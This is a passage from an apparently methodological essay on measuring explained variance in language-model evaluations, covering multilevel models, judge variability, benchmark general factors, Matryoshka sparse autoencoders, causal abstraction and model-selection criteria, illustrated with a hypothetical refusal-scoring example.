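Multilevel models also improve the estimates for individual prompts. Suppose that a harmful story scores 75 on its only run, while harmful stories average 55. The high score may be partly luck. A multilevel model therefore moves the estimate towards the average, and gives the prompt's own score a weight of

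45 ÷ (45 + 30 ÷ R)

After one run, the weight is 0.6 and the estimate is 67. If the average is still 75 after ten runs, the weight is 0.94 and the estimate is about 74. Statisticians call this method partial pooling and the movement towards the group's average shrinkage. Shrinkage makes researchers less likely to build a theory on prompts that merely had odd runs.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, adapts these methods to AI evaluations, including ones with fewer than 20 data points. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores and has a much wider margin of error. The plain average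 is better for measuring performance on the average question, and the multilevel estimate is better for the average domain. Two domains also provide little evidence of how much domains vary in general, so the estimate of that variance depends heavily on the assumptions that Luettgau and colleagues state in advance.

Groups can be nested or crossed. Runs are nested within prompts, because the third run of one prompt has no special connection to the third run of another. Models and prompts are crossed if every model receives every prompt. For a crossed design with repeated runs, the score of model m on run r of prompt p is:

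Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Here μ is the overall mean, α_m is how far model m tends to score above or below it, and β_p is the same for prompt p. The interaction (αβ)_mp covers prompts that raise one model's score more than another's, and ε_mpr is the difference between runs. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

Researchers score an explanation by adding its distinctions to such a model as fixed effects. The biologists Nakagawa and Schielzeth proposed two versions of R² for this case. Marginal R² is the share of variance explained by the fixed effects, and conditional R² is the share explained by the fixed and random effects together. With the four kinds of refusal prompt as fixed effects and individual prompts as a random effect, marginal R² is 95.0% and conditional R² is 98.0%. Only marginal R² measures the explanation. Without the four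 kinds, conditional R² would still be 98.0%, because the prompt effects would account for every stable difference between prompts.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reports a marginal R² from tests of whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment. In 800 conversations with eight chatbots, a language model played one of four users and followed a script in which the user grew more attached. The script and the chatbot accounted for 42.8% of the variance in the overall score. Of the remaining variance, 3.1% lay between users and 17.9% between conversations, which implies a conditional R² of about 55%. The extra 12 points come from knowing which user and which conversation produced a score, without knowing how they differed.

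### What studies of language models have found

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) fitted the crossed model above to data from 12 language models and ten prompts, with 100 runs of each model-prompt pair. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. Automatic scoring rated how original the ideas were and counted them.

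| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt together | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The noise ceilings for single runs are therefore 89.4% for originality and 66.3% for the number of ideas. The ceilings are lower for explanations of a single model, because the total variance then excludes differences between models. For a typical model in this study, the ceiling would be about 82% for originality and about 31% for the number of ideas. An explanation that accounted for 30% of the variance in how many ideas such a model produces would therefore capture nearly all the variance due to differences between these prompts, even though 30% sounds low.

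In *Stable Personas*, by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), the wording of the persona prompt seems to have little effect on questionnaire scores. Seven models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or got no persona, then filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The study used three versions of each persona prompt and 50 runs per condition. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in ratings by other models. The model and the prompt version each accounted for less than 1% of the variance in self-reports.

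The persona explains such a large share of the variance because the instructions differed so much. The average self-report was 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one. The moderate persona averaged 18.5, and models without a persona averaged 14.7. If the study had compared only those last two conditions, in equal numbers, the persona would have explained about 17% of the variance. The results of the bottle study also depend on its design. Several of its prompts asked for original ideas but none asked for more ideas, so prompts explained much of the variance in originality and little of the variance in quantity.

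The tiny share for wording in the persona study is also misleading. Compared with a plain-text version of the prompt, a version with numerical ratings lowered the moderate persona's average self-report from 21.1 to 15.1 but raised the high persona's from 28.2 to 30.1. These effects partly cancel when averaged over personas. The statistical model had no term for the interaction between wording and persona, so this variation was counted in the 6.8% residual, which therefore overstates the randomness between runs.

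Shares can differ even when the underlying variances are the same, because some papers divide up the variance of an average rather than of single scores. Messing does this to find out what makes an evaluation's overall result uncertain. For example, with 100 harmful stories and ten runs each, if single scores have a variance of 45 from prompts and 30 from runs, runs account for 40% of the total. In the variance of the overall average, prompts contribute 45 ÷ 100 and runs 30 ÷ 1,000, so the share for runs falls to about 6%. This is why run-to-run noise makes up less than 0.5% in Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, even though it was large for individual items. His figures can't be compared with those in the table above.

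The largest source of variance in that analysis was the choice of judge, the language model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. Differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%. On a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2%.

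A language model often assigns the behavior score, so the choice of judge matters to the standard. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models rate 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with analysts. Averaged over 13 measures, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and 32.2% from models scoring particular transcripts differently. The transcripts' share was 74% for sentiment but 4% for the proportion of specific words, even though the instructions for that measure specified what to count.

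Repeated runs with one judge don't reveal this kind of error, since the judge may make the same mistake every time. The noise ceiling will then look high, but some of the variance below it will come from the judge's mistakes. Checking that two judges rank things alike is not enough either, because they can still disagree about the size of the differences. The two judges used by Singh and colleagues put the eight chatbots in almost the same order, but the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest according to one judge and 2.4 times according to the other.

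The fewer prompts, models or personas a study includes, the less we can infer from its variance shares about others. If a researcher draws ten prompts at random from a normally distributed population and measures them without noise, the 95% confidence interval for the variance among all such prompts still runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it. With three prompts, as in the persona study, it runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. Haase and colleagues report an interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompts' share of the variance in originality, but they resampled only the runs, so the interval applies to their ten prompts and not to prompts in general. Singh and colleagues do warn that four users is a small sample.

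A single faulty prompt can also dominate the variance. In Messing's analysis of four prompt versions on the multiple-choice test, terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance. A fifth version omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

### Where variation lies and why

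A variance component shows where variation lies, but not why it lies there. A very large component is easy to mistake for an explanation, as with scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu applied it to 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, with each benchmark's scores rescaled to have a variance of 1. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, or 79.4%.

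Most other analyses also find that one general factor dominates, though their methods differ. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), put its share of the variance at 65.6% across 591 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) at 75% across 156 models. An earlier study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three substantial factors. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), reports that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% once models trained to reason at length arrived, but those figures come from eight and four models, too few to establish a decline.

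The coarse explanation "models differ in general ability" accounts for about 80% of the variance in scores, but the component behind it is a summary of those same scores. Krakauer borrows from psychology the distinction between a general factor as a statistical regularity and as a cause. Scores could rise together because of a single capacity, but also because of shared training data or because developers improve everything at once.

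Release date is measured independently of the scores, and Zhu found that it accounts for about half of the variance in the main factor. This is a real but shallow prediction, because date stands in for all the changes in data, size and training methods that come with newer models. Removing the effect of date lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval around that drop includes zero.

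Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. The small factors therefore seem to carry some information that the average misses, though the advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. These figures concern differences between models, so they don't help to explain why a single model refuses one request and answers another.

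The variance of 45 between refusal prompts of the same kind shows that something about individual prompts matters. With enough runs, a multilevel model will estimate the effect of each tested prompt precisely. But for a new prompt, it can only predict the average for that kind, because nobody has measured the new prompt's effect. An explanation has to name a property that anyone can check in a new prompt, such as whether it mentions a particular poison, and use it to predict the score before the AI model answers.

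## Building levels that refine one another

A researcher who has found several properties that predict refusal still has to put them in order. A single prompt can ask for something harmful, take the form of a story and mention a poison. The increments in explained variance add up only if each level refines the one above it. Researchers can usually arrange the same properties in several ways that meet this condition.

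### Nested kinds of prompt

A level is a partition of the prompts into kinds, and it refines another level if each of its kinds lies inside a single kind of the other. "Harmful or not" does not refine "fiction or not", because harmful requests include both stories and plain requests. "Fiction or not" does not refine "harmful or not" either, because stories can be harmful or harmless. Sorting prompts by both harm and fiction gives four kinds and refines both levels, so a researcher can add the two distinctions in either order.

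When half the prompts are harmful, plain requests have a mean refusal score of 50 and stories a mean of 30. Each is 10 points from the overall mean, so "fiction or not" explains 100 of the 1,500 in total variance, or 6.7%, when it comes first. Adding harm then explains another 88.3%. Both series end at 95.0%, although each distinction's share depends on the order.

Under the standard, the coarsest level should account for most of the variance, which favors starting with harm here. But the choice depends on the prompts. Suppose a company tests the same chatbot on prompts that are 95% harmful and still split evenly between plain requests and stories. "Harmful or not" now explains 33.8% of the variance and "fiction or not" explains 52.5%, so fiction should come first.

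A partition that predicts well may draw distinctions that have no effect. If people who type in capital letters make more harmful requests, capitals will predict refusal, even if retyping a request in capitals changes nothing. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) separates an observational partition, which groups inputs that predict the same outcomes, from a causal partition, which groups inputs that produce the same outcomes when set by intervention. It proves that the observational partition refines the causal one, except on a set of probability distributions of measure zero. A search for predictive distinctions will therefore almost never miss a causal one, though some of the distinctions it finds may have no effect.

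### Coarse variables inside the model

The same idea applies inside the network. A map takes a detailed state, such as an activation with thousands of numbers, to the values of a few coarse variables. One map refines another if you can work out the coarser variables from the finer ones. Causal abstraction is the study of when a model built from coarse variables correctly describes the causes in the detailed model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) presents causal abstraction as a formal version of the idea that high-level and low-level descriptions of a network can serve different explanatory goals.

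*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) discusses the main condition, consistency. If different changes to the details change a coarse variable in the same way, they must have the same effect on the other coarse variables. For example, suppose a model has one detector for poisons and another for weapons, and a researcher defines "danger" as their sum. If a one-point rise in either detector raises the refusal score equally, "danger" is a sound coarse variable. If the poison detector has twice the effect, raising danger by one point has no single effect, and the explanation has to include the two detectors separately. Researchers can look for such failures with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another.

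*Phenomenological Causality* casts doubt on whether the coarse variables people use in everyday causal talk meet any such condition. In its example, X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. Someone who studies only the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys will conclude that X causes Y if they can change only X₁, and that Y causes X if they can change only Y₂. This is less of a problem for neural networks than for economies, because researchers can set any number inside a network. But researchers who claim that danger causes refusal should still specify how they raised the danger.

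### Refining without waste

The best coarse explanation may not lead to the best fine one. Suppose four kinds of request are equally common and have mean refusal scores of 0, 40, 60 and 100, with no variance within each kind. A researcher wants to sort them into two groups at the first level and three at the second.

| Grouping of the scores | Number of groups | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
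| 0 and 40; 60 and 100 | 2 | 69.2% |
| 0; 40, 60 and 100 | 2 | 64.1% |
| 0 and 40; 60; 100 | 3 | 84.6% |
| 0; 40 and 60; 100 | 3 | 96.2% |

The best pair of groups separates 40 from 60, but the best three groups put them together. A researcher who starts with the best pair can therefore reach only 84.6% at the second level. One who starts with the slightly worse pair, which puts 0 in its own group, can reach 96.2%.

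Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, worked out when this kind of loss can be avoided. In their setting, a sender describes some data in a few bits and later sends more bits to improve the description. The sender refines without waste if the description at each stage is as accurate as any description of the same length. This is possible exactly when the best coarse and fine descriptions can form a Markov chain:

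data → fine description → coarse description

In such a chain, the coarse description is the fine one with some detail removed, so anyone who knows the fine description learns nothing more about the coarse one by looking at the data.

Data that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution meet the condition when squared error measures accuracy. If the data have variance σ², the smallest number of bits per value that brings the mean squared error down to D is:

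R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² ÷ D)

Each bit therefore cuts the error to a quarter. One bit explains 75% of the variance and two bits explain 93.75%. A sender who stops after one bit and then resumes loses nothing, because the second bit cuts the remaining error to a quarter again. For any two errors D₁ and D₂, with D₂ smaller, the costs add up exactly:

½ log₂(σ² ÷ D₁) + ½ log₂(D₁ ÷ D₂) = ½ log₂(σ² ÷ D₂)

The Markov chain for this case starts with a coarse description of variance σ² − D₁. Adding an independent correction of variance D₁ − D₂ gives the fine description, and then adding an independent error of variance D₂ gives the data.

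These rates assume that the sender describes long blocks of values together. If the sender describes one value at a time, the best single bit gives the value's sign, which explains only 63.7% of the variance. For a variance of 1, the best four intervals have boundaries at 0 and about ±0.98, so they refine that split. The best eight have boundaries at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75, so they do not refine the best four. Explanations that sort prompts into kinds also handle one prompt at a time, so this less favorable result applies better to them.

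Longer blocks do not always help. Equitz and Cover give a case with three possible values, 1, 2 and 3, where 2 is rare and accuracy is measured by absolute error. For certain pairs of error levels, the best coarse description uses all three values and the best fine one uses only 1 and 3. The fine description lacks a distinction that is present in the coarse one, so blurring cannot recover it. But if every wrong value counts as equally wrong, refinement without waste is always possible for a finite set of values.

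A researcher can measure how much explained variance is lost to nesting by also fitting the best explanation with the same number of kinds, without requiring it to refine the level above. In the example with four scores, the loss is 96.2% minus 84.6%, or about 11.5 percentage points.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Some methods find the levels automatically. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* starts at the lowest level with a simple explanation of the model's behavior around each example. It then increases a penalty on differences between the explanations of similar examples until the explanations merge into groups and finally into one. On failure data for industrial pumps in 2,500 wells, an intermediate level separated pumps of the same type by manufacturer, and experts confirmed that these groups behaved differently.

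For language models, one approach is to build levels into an SAE. Training an ordinary SAE favors using few dictionary entries per activation. As the dictionary grows, this pressure causes feature splitting, in which separate entries for commas, periods and question marks replace a general one such as "punctuation mark". It also causes absorption, in which a general entry stops responding to cases that a specialized one covers, so an entry for female names may come to mean "female names except Lily".

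Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, counter this with dictionaries that sit inside larger ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train all the dictionaries together to minimize:

loss = sum over dictionary sizes m of (squared error using only the first m entries) + a standard auxiliary term

The first entries have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so they tend to become general. Later entries are used only in the larger dictionaries, so they can specialize.

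Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 entries. With about 40 entries active at a time, the full dictionary explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 72% for an ordinary SAE. They measured absorption as how often the entry for words starting with a given letter failed to activate because an entry for a specific word activated instead. The absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary SAE, but training took about 50% longer.

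Nesting has a drawback here too, since the nested dictionaries explained less of the variance than separately trained SAEs of matching sizes. In another test, giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the training loss brought the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction in place close to that of an ordinary SAE, but made absorption worse. It seems worth losing two percentage points of variance to get general entries whose labels are accurate.

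These dictionaries keep every earlier entry, as refinement requires, but they describe activations, not behavior. There is also more than one such series of levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same valuable features across training runs or sparsity settings. *Tree SAE* (2026) is a more recent example of work on hierarchical dictionaries.

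### Large interactions and their parts

Levels can also come from combinations of properties. An interaction is the part of a combination's effect that its members' smaller effects do not account for. In the refusal example, let h be +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and let s be +1 for stories and −1 for plain requests. The four mean scores then follow from one formula:

score = 40 + 35h − 10s − 10hs

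When the four kinds are equally common, the terms are uncorrelated, and each contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance. Harm contributes 1,225, fiction 100 and their interaction 100. A first level with only the separate effects of harm and fiction explains 88.3% of the total variance, and adding the interaction explains another 6.7%.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, do this for the words of a single prompt. They hide random subsets of the words and record how the model's output changes. The output is a sum of terms like those above, with one term for every combination of words. They look for a short list of terms with a high explained variance across the masked versions of the prompt. A prompt of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check.

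An earlier method, SPEX, relied on only a few combinations mattering much, but it still needed about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* also uses the fact that when a combination has a strong interaction, the smaller combinations within it tend to have strong interactions too. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, Butler and colleagues took the combinations with the strongest interactions and removed one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the strongest. They found these interactions with SPEX, which does not assume such a hierarchy, so the result is not circular.

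*ProxySPEX* fits gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of small decision trees, to the masked outputs. Such trees find a combination more easily if its parts also have effects. The method converts the trees into interaction terms, keeps the largest, and may then re-estimate their coefficients from the masked outputs. About 200 terms were enough on two of the datasets. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a successor, ProxySHAP, that computes interaction scores directly from the trees.

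Across four datasets, *ProxySPEX* was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a method that gives each word or other part of the input a separate weight. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The same procedure can also be applied to attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). On a history test, removing the sets of heads it chose reduced a Llama model's accuracy less than removing those chosen from separate weights.

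The trees do poorly if an important combination has no important parts, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. A model that refused only when two harmless-looking phrases appeared together could be such a case. The scores are also computed on versions of one prompt with about half the words missing, which no user would send, so a high explained variance doesn't show that the same interactions matter across ordinary prompts.

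### Evidence against a natural hierarchy

Dictionaries of different sizes mostly don't reveal parts of the same hierarchy, as they should if a network had one natural set of levels. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) that only about a third of the entries in a dictionary of twice the size represent new concepts. The others cover concepts similar to the old ones more sparsely, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply add detail to a smaller one. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the entries themselves and found that many break down into smaller parts.

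Features don't always form a tree either. When Bussmann and colleagues linked features across SAEs of increasing size, some of the finer features had several parents. They kept only the most similar parent to make the diagrams readable. A feature for poisonings in detective novels might likewise belong under both harm and fiction.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a is 1 for plain harmful requests and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 for harmful stories and 0 otherwise. The mean refusal score is then 5 + 90a + 50b, which has no interaction term. In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) points out more generally that adding or removing variables can change the order of the interactions in a description. Anyone who claims that a simpler model can replace a more complex one should therefore state which models are allowed, what they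 must reproduce and how closely.

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for one true decomposition and instead judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose. Biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity at one level and explain it by ion channels at the next, and neither level is more real. In this view, feature splitting looks like a failure only if one expects a single correct set of features. I find this persuasive for splitting, since "punctuation mark" is still the union of the narrower features. The argument is less persuasive for absorption, because a feature labeled "female names" that doesn't fire on "Lily" will mislead its users whatever their purpose.

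Some levels may be more stable than others, even if there is no single correct level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that separately trained SAEs can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. Its advice to test adjacent levels applies in both directions, so someone who finds a population-level pattern should also check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behavior.

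### When a coarse level is enough

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a test for when an explanation can leave out details. Details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing them can affect the outcome, but not while the coarse variables are held fixed. Philosophers often use the example of a pigeon trained to peck at any shade of red. Changing the target from scarlet to green stops the pecking, but changing it from scarlet to crimson does not, so the exact shade is irrelevant once we know that the target is red.

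By this test, sorting requests into harmful and harmless is not enough to explain refusal, because fiction still lowers the score for harmful requests. Three categories are enough to account for fiction's effect on refusal: harmless requests, plain harmful requests and harmful stories. Other outcomes may need more categories. For example, the length or style of the reply may differ between plain harmless requests and harmless stories.

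If all further details are conditionally irrelevant, finer levels explain no additional variance. The reverse does not follow, because the relevant details may never vary in the prompts tested. Woodward accepts weaker versions of the test, in which the details are irrelevant for almost all values or for those most likely to occur. Researchers can measure such near-irrelevance for a particular input distribution by how much additional variance the finer level explains. *Software in the natural world* (2024) defines a similar condition for systems that change over time. A coarse description is informationally closed if, given the description's past, knowing the system's detailed state does not improve predictions of the description's future.

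Woodward claims only that a coarse explanation that passes the test is no worse than a detailed one. He is responding to an objection in Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014). Interventionists hold that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Woodward had argued that explanations should also be proportional, meaning that they should cite causes just specific enough for their effects. This seems to favor "red" over "scarlet" as the cause of a pigeon's pecking. Franklin-Hall replied that it depends on which alternative scarlet is contrasted with. A variable with the values scarlet and cyan matches pecking and not pecking as well as one with the values red and not red, so proportionality favors neither.

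Requiring the explanation to cover every possible cause instead makes it too broad. The best explanation is then that the pigeon saw a red target, or received food, or felt a tickle, or had its brain stimulated. Franklin-Hall complains that such explanations give hardly any information about what actually happened. Preferring causes that work under many background conditions does not help, because anyone can write those conditions into the list of causes.

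The explained-variance standard can rule out the scarlet and cyan variable, because a level must assign every input to a kind, and a sorting that covers only scarlet and cyan fails as soon as the inputs include other colors. The long list is a more serious problem. "Prompts of the kind that this model refuses" could explain nearly all the variance in refusal without showing why the model refuses them.

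Woodward replies that causes that can vary independently should remain separate variables. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to a tickle, and a single combined variable cannot represent that difference. He offers no general rule for when to combine variables. Franklin-Hall thinks that interventionists need a further limit, based either on which properties are natural or on human interests and practices. For AI models, it seems enough to require that someone can tell which kind a new prompt belongs to without running the model. This requirement rules out "prompts of the kind that this model refuses" but allows a complicated list of topics.

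### Causation across scales

Theories of causal emergence make a stronger claim, that a coarse description can carry more causal information than a detailed one. The usual measure is effective information, the number of bits a system's next state reveals about its current state when the current state is set to each possible state equally often. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) applies the same measure to groups of states, setting the system to each group equally often and, within a group, to each detailed state equally often.

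For example, a system might have four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth, it always returns to the fourth. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three states into one raises this to 1 bit, because each of the two resulting states always leads to itself.

The gain comes entirely from changing the interventions. Setting all four states equally often puts the system in the large group three times as often as in the fourth state. If we keep those frequencies for the grouped system, it also has 0.81 bits. Explained variance uses the same input distribution at every level, so a coarse level cannot explain more than its refinement.

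In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes a way to divide causation among scales. He treats the scales as slices of one larger object and calculates what each contributes that the others do not. His method is the closest causal counterpart to the increments in explained variance. Hoel demonstrates it on Markov chains, for which he can list the probability of moving from any state to any other. Nobody could write out such a list for the activations of a large language model, so researchers would first have to choose a manageable set of coarse variables.

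## Computing what each level adds

After ordering the levels, a researcher has to estimate how much explained variance each one adds to the level above. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the importance of a group of variables as the R² of the best possible prediction from all the variables, minus the R² of the best possible prediction without that group. If the group consists of the distinctions made only at the finer level, this difference is the explained variance that level adds. The definition doesn't depend on any one prediction method, so a researcher can estimate the difference with a table of means, a decision tree or a neural network.

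### Fitting both levels

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the prompts at random into, say, five groups, keeping all runs of the same prompt together.
2. Set one group aside. On the other four, estimate the mean score of each kind of prompt, once for the coarse level's kinds and once for the finer level's.
3. Use both sets of means to predict the scores in the group set aside, and compute both explained variances there.
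4. Repeat with each group set aside in turn, average the results for each level, and subtract the coarse average from the fine one.

Williamson and colleagues call this cross-fitting. It matters because a finer level always fits the prompts used to estimate its means at least as well as the coarser level. Suppose someone takes 400 prompts from the refusal example, 100 of each kind, and splits each kind into 20 smaller groups by an irrelevant property, so that each mean comes from five prompts. The true increment is zero. The explained variance would appear to rise by about one percentage point on those 400 prompts. It would fall by about one point on new prompts, because a mean of five scores is a noisier estimate than a mean of 100.

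To get a confidence interval, the researcher computes how much the finer level reduces the squared error on each held-out prompt. When "fiction or not" refines "harmful or not", the reduction averages 200. If the scores within each kind are normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 316. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 316 ÷ √400, or about 16. The 95% interval for the increment is then 13.3% plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. Williamson and colleagues also allow for error in the estimate of the total variance, but this hardly changes the interval here.

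*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) similarly fits the model with and without a variable on one half of the data, then computes an interval for the excess error on the other half. It also gives intervals for the median excess error, which a few extreme prompts can't distort. But the median would be a poor choice for the refusal example. Fiction makes no difference to the harmless half of the prompts, so the median is zero even though the mean is 200.

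### Tests and criteria for a further level

The oldest way to check an increment is the F-test, which compares the improvement per added parameter with the error that remains. In notes from the University of Texas, the formula amounts to:

F = [(RSS of coarse level − RSS of fine level) ÷ added parameters] ÷ [RSS of fine level ÷ (n − parameters of fine level)]

RSS is the residual sum of squares, meaning the sum of the squared errors, and n is the number of prompts. With 400 prompts, the coarse level leaves 400 × 275 = 110,000 and the fine level 400 × 75 = 30,000. The coarse level has two means and the fine level four, so:

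F = (80,000 ÷ 2) ÷ (30,000 ÷ 396) = 528

If fiction made no difference, F would average about 1 and exceed 3.0 only 5% of the time, so a value of 528 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are under each level. Its statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. With normally distributed errors, this equals n × ln(RSS of coarse level ÷ RSS of fine level), or about 520 here, above the 5% threshold of 6.0. According to SAS, the statistical software company, the two approaches agree exactly for ordinary linear models but only roughly for more complex models, such as those with unequal variances. The likelihood-ratio test is the more natural choice when the behavior score is yes or no.

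Both tests ask whether an improvement this large could be luck. Two other criteria instead give each level a score, and the level with the lowest score wins:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × parameters

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + ln(n) × parameters

In the example, the fiction level lowers the first term by 520. Its two extra parameters add 4 to the penalty under AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and 12 under BIC (the Bayesian information criterion), so both favor the finer level.

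According to Ding, Tarokh and Yang's *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data, while BIC identifies the smallest true model with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, provided that a true model is among the candidates. Cross-validation, the held-out testing used in the four steps above, makes no assumption about the form of the model. It behaves like AIC when one data point is held out at a time, and like BIC when far more data are held out than used for fitting. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites a proof that, in regression, no procedure can both reliably find the true model and achieve the best worst-case rate of prediction error.

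For language models, prediction seems the better goal, because no short list of prompt types is likely to describe refusal exactly. But when Ding and colleagues simulated data from a process that none of their candidate models matched exactly, the model that predicted best became larger as the sample grew. The number of levels a study supports may therefore reflect how many prompts the researchers ran as well as how the AI model behaves.

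All these calculations assume independent scores. Suppose a researcher runs 40 prompts ten times each and treats the results as 400 separate prompts. In the refusal example, the variance is 45 between prompts of the same kind and 30 between runs of the same prompt. A distinction with no effect would then produce an average F of about 7 instead of 1, and would usually look significant. Averaging each prompt's runs first, or using a multilevel model, avoids this problem.

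Searching through many candidate distinctions also causes false positives. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* suggests dividing the accepted error rate by the number of variables tested, so someone who tries 20 distinctions would test each at 0.25% instead of 5%. A simpler precaution is to search on one set of prompts and measure the increment on another.

### Significant but trivial

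Suppose that prompts whose first word has an even number of letters really do score one point higher, on average, within every kind. If they make up half the prompts, this distinction explains 0.25 of the total variance of 1,500, or less than 0.02%. It adds one parameter to the four-kind level. If the sample reflects the true means and variances exactly, the criteria give these verdicts:

| Prompts | F | F-test at 5% | AIC | BIC |
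|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.3 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| 2,000 | 6.7 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| 10,000 | 33.4 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The distinction is equally unimportant in every row. With enough prompts, any real difference becomes statistically significant, and a study of a language model can easily include 10,000 prompts.

Williamson and colleagues recommend testing whether the increment exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, rather than zero. The usual interval is unreliable when the true increment is zero, because the two levels then make nearly the same predictions, and the difference between their errors hardly varies enough to give a meaningful standard error. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the coarse level's explained variance on one half of the prompts and the fine level's on the other half. In the refusal example, this widens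 the interval for fiction from ±2.1 points to about ±3.4. With a threshold of one percentage point, fiction still passes easily, and the first-word distinction fails no matter how many prompts the researcher adds.

The threshold is a judgment about what matters, and a researcher can easily set it too high. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, trained a linear model to imitate a small neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. The imitation captured about 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. When predicting actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the imitation had 0.78, the same as a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The network's entire advantage over a linear model was in the 8% that the imitation missed. A researcher who ignored increments below 10% would have had no reason to examine that 8%.

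### Why the order changes the shares

Hierarchical regression means adding variables to a regression in a chosen order and reporting the rise in explained variance at each step. The "hierarchy" is the order of entry, not the grouping of data in a multilevel model. UNC's *Soci709 Module 8* course notes write the reduction in squared error at a step as SSR(X₂, X₃ | X₁), the "extra sum of squares" from adding X₂ and X₃ to a model that already contains X₁. A paper that reports only that fiction "explains 13.3%" omits the part after the bar, which lists the variables already in the model.

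In the even mix of prompts, harm and fiction are independent, so their shares depend on the order in which they are added only because they interact. The interaction's variance of 100 goes to whichever distinction is added second, because an explanation can't capture a difference that depends on both until it includes both.

Correlation between the distinctions also affects the shares. Suppose people mostly use stories to disguise harmful requests, so that 40% of prompts are harmful stories, 40% are plain harmless requests, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. The mean scores of the four kinds stay the same, and the total variance is now 1,044.

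| Order | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, then fiction | 1,225 + 200 | 841 + 128 |
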